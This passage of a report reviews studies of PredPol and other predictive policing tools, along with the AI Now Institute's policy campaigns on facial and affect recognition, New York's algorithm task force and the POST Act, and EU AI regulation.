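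*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), an independent study of a later PredPol deployment, was less reassuring. It covered a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, which Jabri agreed not to name. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the areas officers were told to patrol. PredPol kept generating the old predictions in the background, so Jabri could compare areas officers had been sent to with similar areas that the old predictions still picked but officers were no longer shown.

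Jabri found that the patrols reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 target areas. They also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime, mainly because arrests of white people fell. She found weaker evidence that more Black people were arrested after traffic incidents. The two studies can both be right, because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri measured what happened when police patrolled the chosen areas. Neither study tested whether biased records had put the target areas in the wrong places.

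### Evaluations from 2026

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes that there is little research on the accuracy of predictive crime maps. It cites an investigation by The Markup, a news outlet, which found that predictions in the US were often orders of magnitude higher in neighborhoods that were not mostly white. This is evidence about actual forecasts, which the "Dirty Data" study lacked. The gap is worrying, but without an independent measure of crime in those neighborhoods, it doesn't show how much of the difference was error.

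The most detailed new evaluation is the Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues. They compared PredPol's published method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recent crime has been densest. Each simulation covered 300 days. Officers detected some of the crimes near them, and the public reported 40% of crimes in half of the scenarios and none in the others. The records of these detected and reported crimes determined the next day's patrols.

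Feedback loops biased both methods. PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. The authors concluded that it was fairer in the short term but amplified bias faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. Their detailed results are more mixed. In five scenarios, a racial gap in police presence developed fastest under a hot-spot method that used only the last month's data.

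In some scenarios of the Baltimore simulation, the extra police went to white neighborhoods, unlike in the Oakland simulation. This weakens the claim that feedback always harms minority neighborhoods, and it supports testing each city separately. The Baltimore simulation also suggests that a department wouldn't escape the problem by going back to simpler crime maps. But it treated the city's police records as the true pattern of crime, so it could show how patrols distort new data, but not how much past misconduct had already distorted those records.

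*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) compares the records of similar areas to find inconsistencies in how crimes were reported. These inconsistencies could show an auditor where to look, but the paper cautions that they are not estimates of missing crime and do not establish what caused them.

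## What did AI Now publish and ask for in these years?

From late 2019, AI Now asked governments to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings and to keep supposed emotion-reading software out of important decisions. It also pressed New York City to disclose the automated systems its agencies and police used. Nill Sánchez was a named author of only one of the main publications, the AI Now 2019 Report. The institute had worked on policy since 2018, and much of the growth in its testimony and comments to lawmakers came before she arrived.

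### The AI Now 2019 Report

In the report, Crawford and colleagues reviewed the year's campaigns against harmful uses of AI and made 12 recommendations. Their main finding was that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers had put most of the pressure on companies and governments to limit how they used AI, and that companies' own ethics statements had mattered much less.

A dispute at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brooklyn apartment complex, shows the kind of pressure they meant. In late 2018 the landlord announced a plan to replace key fobs with facial recognition, as Whittaker recounted in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020). Tenants organized against it, and the landlord dropped the plan in November 2019.

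The finding is plausible, but it rests on a collection of cases, and public campaigns are easier to find than products a company quietly shelved on internal advice, which rarely make the news. Some of the authors had also taken part in the movements they were assessing. Whittaker, for example, had helped lead worker organizing at Google before she left in July 2019.

Two of the recommendations concerned facial recognition and affect recognition, which are easy to confuse. Facial recognition usually means identifying a person or checking that they are who they claim to be. Affect recognition is supposed to infer a person's emotions or character, often from the face. The Next Web described companies using it to judge whether job applicants were truthful and whether factory workers were paying attention.

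Crawford and colleagues wanted regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities. They also asked governments and businesses to stop using facial recognition in sensitive social and political contexts until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulations were in place. Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report* merged the two requests into a ban on "facial recognition and similar technologies" in important decisions.

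The difference comes from what is wrong with each technology. If faces don't reliably show what people feel, better engineering won't make affect recognition work, so there is little reason to wait for more research. Facial recognition can correctly identify people, and the institute worried mainly about what powerful organizations would do with it.

Both demands were stronger than the institute's position a year earlier. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) had called for "stringent regulation" of the two technologies, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now Institute calls for regulation of facial recognition*. Nill Sánchez did not co-author the 2018 report.

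In 2019, AI Now recommended that workers have the right to contest exploitative or invasive AI, with help from unions. It also recommended that technology workers have the right to know what they are building and to contest harmful uses of it. The founders had discussed many of the same topics in their symposium talk that October, including worker organizing and AI's effect on the climate, according to the institute.

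### New York's task force

The institute's most detailed policy work concerned New York City, where it was based. In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or carry out policing. City officials doubted this was feasible and feared people would use the code to game or attack the systems. By December the council had removed all the disclosure requirements. The version it passed, 47 to 0, only created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee automated decision systems. The task force was the first of its kind in the United States, and Whittaker was a member.

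Richardson edited *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a "shadow report" on the city's task force. Its contributors came from AI Now, civil liberties groups and universities, and included Kak, Dobbe and Fried, but not Nill Sánchez. The report came out on 4 December 2019, two weeks after the city published the task force's official findings, but the contributors had written it before the findings appeared and did not formally review them.

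Their main complaint was that the city never gave the task force the information it needed. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost 11 months after the mayor announced the task force's members, its chairs admitted that it had not agreed on a definition of an automated decision system. It also had not examined any of the systems the city used, although members from outside government had repeatedly asked to. The city did not plan to produce a list of these systems. A week later, AI Now published its own list, compiled from news stories and public documents.

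The public had little part in the process. A coalition of researchers and advocates sent the task force the names of more than 127 experts and organizations, but the task force consulted few of them. At the first public forum, the chairs ended the comment period 30 minutes early after people began asking questions. The chairs held three community meetings that summer without posting the details on the task force's website.

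According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the official report concluded that there were no quick answers on fairness and accountability and that even defining the systems was difficult. On the day of its release, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), a City Hall spokesperson said the officer would continue the task force's work. Richardson replied that the city was trying "to seem like they did something". She called the official report "a disappointment" in PoliticsNY's *"Shadow Report" Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019).

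These critics were not neutral. Whittaker endorsed the shadow report after sitting on the task force, and Richardson had testified on Vacca's bill while working for the New York Civil Liberties Union. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also concluded that the task force "fell short of its mandate", but it had contributed to the shadow report too. The critics' central facts are still hard to dispute, because the chairs made the most damaging admissions at a public hearing.

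The definition was a real problem, however. Richardson and her contributors proposed covering "any software, system, or process" meant to automate, aid or replace human decision-making. That could include a spreadsheet, so they suggested letting agencies exclude minor tools, such as short-lived Excel formulas, if they published their reasons. Any definition needs such a cutoff, but choosing one would have been much easier with a list of the city's actual systems, which the task force lacked.

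The shadow report also proposed that agencies explain an automated decision within 20 days of a request, or within five business days if it concerned something critical such as public benefits. Agencies would have to stop using a system that disproportionately affected a protected group, unless they could publicly justify it and show that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Vendors would have to document their data and tests. According to comments compiled by the AI Now Institute (2019), Richardson had told the task force that vendors often resisted scrutiny by claiming trade secrecy, without evidence that inspections would hurt them competitively.

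### The police disclosure law

Human Rights Watch pointed out when the shadow report appeared that the city's new oversight exempted the tools police use in investigations. A separate bill, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, addressed part of that gap. Genevieve Fried, a technology fellow at AI Now, testified to the council on 18 December 2019 about the need for transparency in police surveillance, according to its *Written Testimony to the New York City Council*.

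The police department opposed the bill, arguing that publishing its surveillance capabilities would endanger covert officers, according to Government Fleet's *NYC Now Requires Disclosure of Police Surveillance Tech* (2020). The council passed the bill by 44 votes to 6 on 18 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. The Brennan Center credited its passage to three years of advocacy by civil rights groups and community activists, so Fried's testimony was a small part of a long campaign.

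In its final form, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 65* (2020) requires the police to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The policy has to explain what the technology can do, whether officers need a court's permission to use it, who else receives the data and whether it could affect some groups more than others. The public then has 45 days to comment. The police commissioner must consider the comments, but nobody outside the department can refuse permission to use the technology.

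The law may not cover predictive policing. It applies to technology that handles "audio, video, location, thermal, biometric, or similar information", and a program that forecasts crime from old police reports doesn't clearly fit that description.

Disclosure also proved hard to enforce. City investigators found that gaps in compliance continued and that surveillance tools were in use without full disclosure, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Passes Expanded POST Act Legislative Package to Strengthen Transparency* (2025). In April 2025 the council passed three more bills, which let the city's Department of Investigation request an itemized list of police surveillance tools and require regular audits of facial recognition. The first measure resembles what the task force had asked for, without success, six years earlier.

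### Whittaker's testimony to Congress

In June 2019, Whittaker warned the House science committee that AI systems were moving outside due process and other democratic protections. On 15 January 2020, five weeks before Nill Sánchez spoke in the European Parliament, Whittaker presented the institute's position on facial recognition to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and asked lawmakers to halt the technology in sensitive social and political contexts.

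She cited failures including eight police trials in London with an average error rate of 96% and a New York trial that correctly identified no drivers. The London figure came from a briefing by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition. It is the share of the system's matches that were wrong, not of all the faces it scanned, so it sounds worse than it is. Still, each wrong match could lead the police to stop an innocent person.

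Whittaker did not think greater accuracy would solve the problem. IBM had used New York police surveillance footage to develop software that could search for people by skin tone. If such a tool worked perfectly, it would make racial profiling easier. Nill Sánchez reasoned similarly about predictive policing, but she emphasized faulty data where Whittaker emphasized the power of whoever operates the system.

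Whittaker supported technical standards and audits but warned against "checkbox certification". A vendor could pass a narrow test and then advertise its product as safe, however the buyer planned to use it. She also wanted the halt to cover private companies, because they develop most of the systems that governments use and can refuse to disclose how those systems work.

### The submission to the European Commission

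The institute applied these arguments to a whole body of law in its June 2020 response to the Commission's white paper on AI. Kak and colleagues made ten recommendations. They repeated the calls for a halt to facial recognition, this time naming policing, education and employment, and for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions. They thank Whittaker, Schultz and an editor in the acknowledgments but not Nill Sánchez, so she is less likely to have had a large uncredited part in the response.

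On predictive policing, the submission went further than the parts of her testimony that reporters quoted. She had proposed impact assessments as a first step. Kak and colleagues wanted them to help decide whether to use a system at all, and said governments should consider moratoriums on public systems with a record of biased results, including predictive policing. They also cited two British studies that found a risk of discrimination in police use of data, including a review of 14 police forces by the civil liberties group Liberty.

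Kak and colleagues opposed the Commission's plan to reserve extra rules for "high-risk" uses. They thought a rigid threshold would create loopholes and that the law should instead apply based on how a system affects people. They also warned against separate rules for "solely automated" decisions, since a human supervisor may lack the knowledge or power to overrule a computer. The EU kept the risk-based approach in the AI Act.

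AI Now's position on emotion recognition had more success. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This is narrower than a ban covering all important decisions, and many other groups had also campaigned for a ban.

### "Regulating Biometrics" and the work of 2021

Kak edited *Regulating Biometrics*, which the institute published in September 2020. Nill Sánchez wrote none of its eight case studies, which compare attempts to control the use of faces, fingerprints and other bodily data. One covers an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting such data without consent, and another examines India's national biometric identity system. Richardson and Stefanie Coyle of the New York Civil Liberties Union wrote about local opposition to facial recognition in the schools of Lockport, New York. The state legislature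 passed a moratorium on biometric technology in schools in July 2020.

It is uncertain whether anything from 2021 belongs to Nill Sánchez's tenure. According to press coverage collected by AI Now, members of Congress cited the "Dirty Data" study in April 2021 when they pressed the Justice Department about its funding of predictive policing tools. That August, AI Now published a study with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Government Partnership on governments' first algorithmic accountability policies. By then the institute could study how such policies worked in practice, which had hardly been possible when New York set up its task force.

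### The case against bans

The main objection to a ban or halt is that the police could no longer use facial recognition to help identify a suspect from a photograph or find a missing person. Narrower rules might prevent abuse while still allowing these uses.

One of Whittaker's own examples supports this objection. Florida police used a low-confidence facial recognition match to identify Willie Allen Lynch as a suspect, and his defense was not told about the match. A law requiring prosecutors to disclose such evidence would have dealt with that failure without stopping the police from using the software. Error rates also vary between products, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology study she cited found that for some of the most accurate algorithms, they differed only slightly between demographic groups.

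In AI Now's answer, Whittaker argued that the technology was spreading without good evidence that it was accurate or useful, and Kak and colleagues wrote that nobody should presume an AI system is needed or beneficial "until proven". Both put the burden of proof on the people who want to use the technology. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary halt, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because the police might eventually produce the evidence. The condition that researchers must first have "fully studied" the risks is so demanding that a halt could last indefinitely.

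The other part of the answer was that surveillance can do more harm when it is accurate than when it isn't. This is the stronger argument, because better software doesn't weaken it. It depends on how far to trust the police and other users with the technology, a political judgment that accuracy tests can't settle.

Kak and colleagues also responded to the broader objection that regulation would make Europe fall behind in an AI "arms race". They argued that this thinking treats every call for restraint as a strategic disadvantage and measures progress by how much AI a country uses. They wanted the Commission to ask whether the systems worked and who would bear the harm.

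### The turn toward policy

AI Now was doing policy work before Nill Sánchez arrived. In 2018 it published its framework for impact assessments and a policy toolkit on algorithmic accountability. It also hired Richardson to direct policy research and joined the coalition advising New York's task force. Its report that year made recommendations to governments.

AI Now's policy work grew quickly in 2019. The oldest policy documents the institute lists include two from 2018 and at least eight from 2019, among them testimony to both houses of Congress and comments to a Pennsylvania sentencing commission. Six of those eight date from before the October 2019 symposium, when Nill Sánchez was still the incoming director. She therefore joined an institute that was already turning toward policy, and her testimony in Brussels continued that trend.

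The count is only a rough guide, because one of the 2019 items is a compilation of other people's comments and the archive is incomplete. A later list from the AI Now Institute has nothing between the March 2020 submissions to Canadian and Australian regulators and April 2023, so it omits the submission Kak and colleagues sent to the Commission in June 2020. The change in the institute's demands is clearer evidence. In 2018 it wanted strict regulation of facial and affect recognition, and a year later it wanted to stop some uses altogether.

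In 2020, the AI Now Institute still described itself as a research institute. After leaving NYU, it began calling itself a "policy research institute", and it now says it looks for "actionable policy windows", meaning moments when a change in policy is possible. It has operated independently since mid-2022. It takes no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it studies, and relies on foundations, whose grants it says are generally not tied to particular projects.

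The funding rule removes an obvious conflict of interest. At the time of the 2018 report, Crawford still worked at Microsoft Research and Whittaker at Google. The rule doesn't make the institute neutral, though, because foundations have their own priorities and the institute openly aims to change policy.

Its recent work focuses more on the AI industry as a whole. In May 2025 Kak testified to a House committee against a proposed ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws, according to the AI Now Institute. In November 2026 the institute opposed a bill in Congress, calling it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). It argued that the bill would speed up data center construction in return for token protections for electricity customers, and would override the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities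 have over large technology companies.
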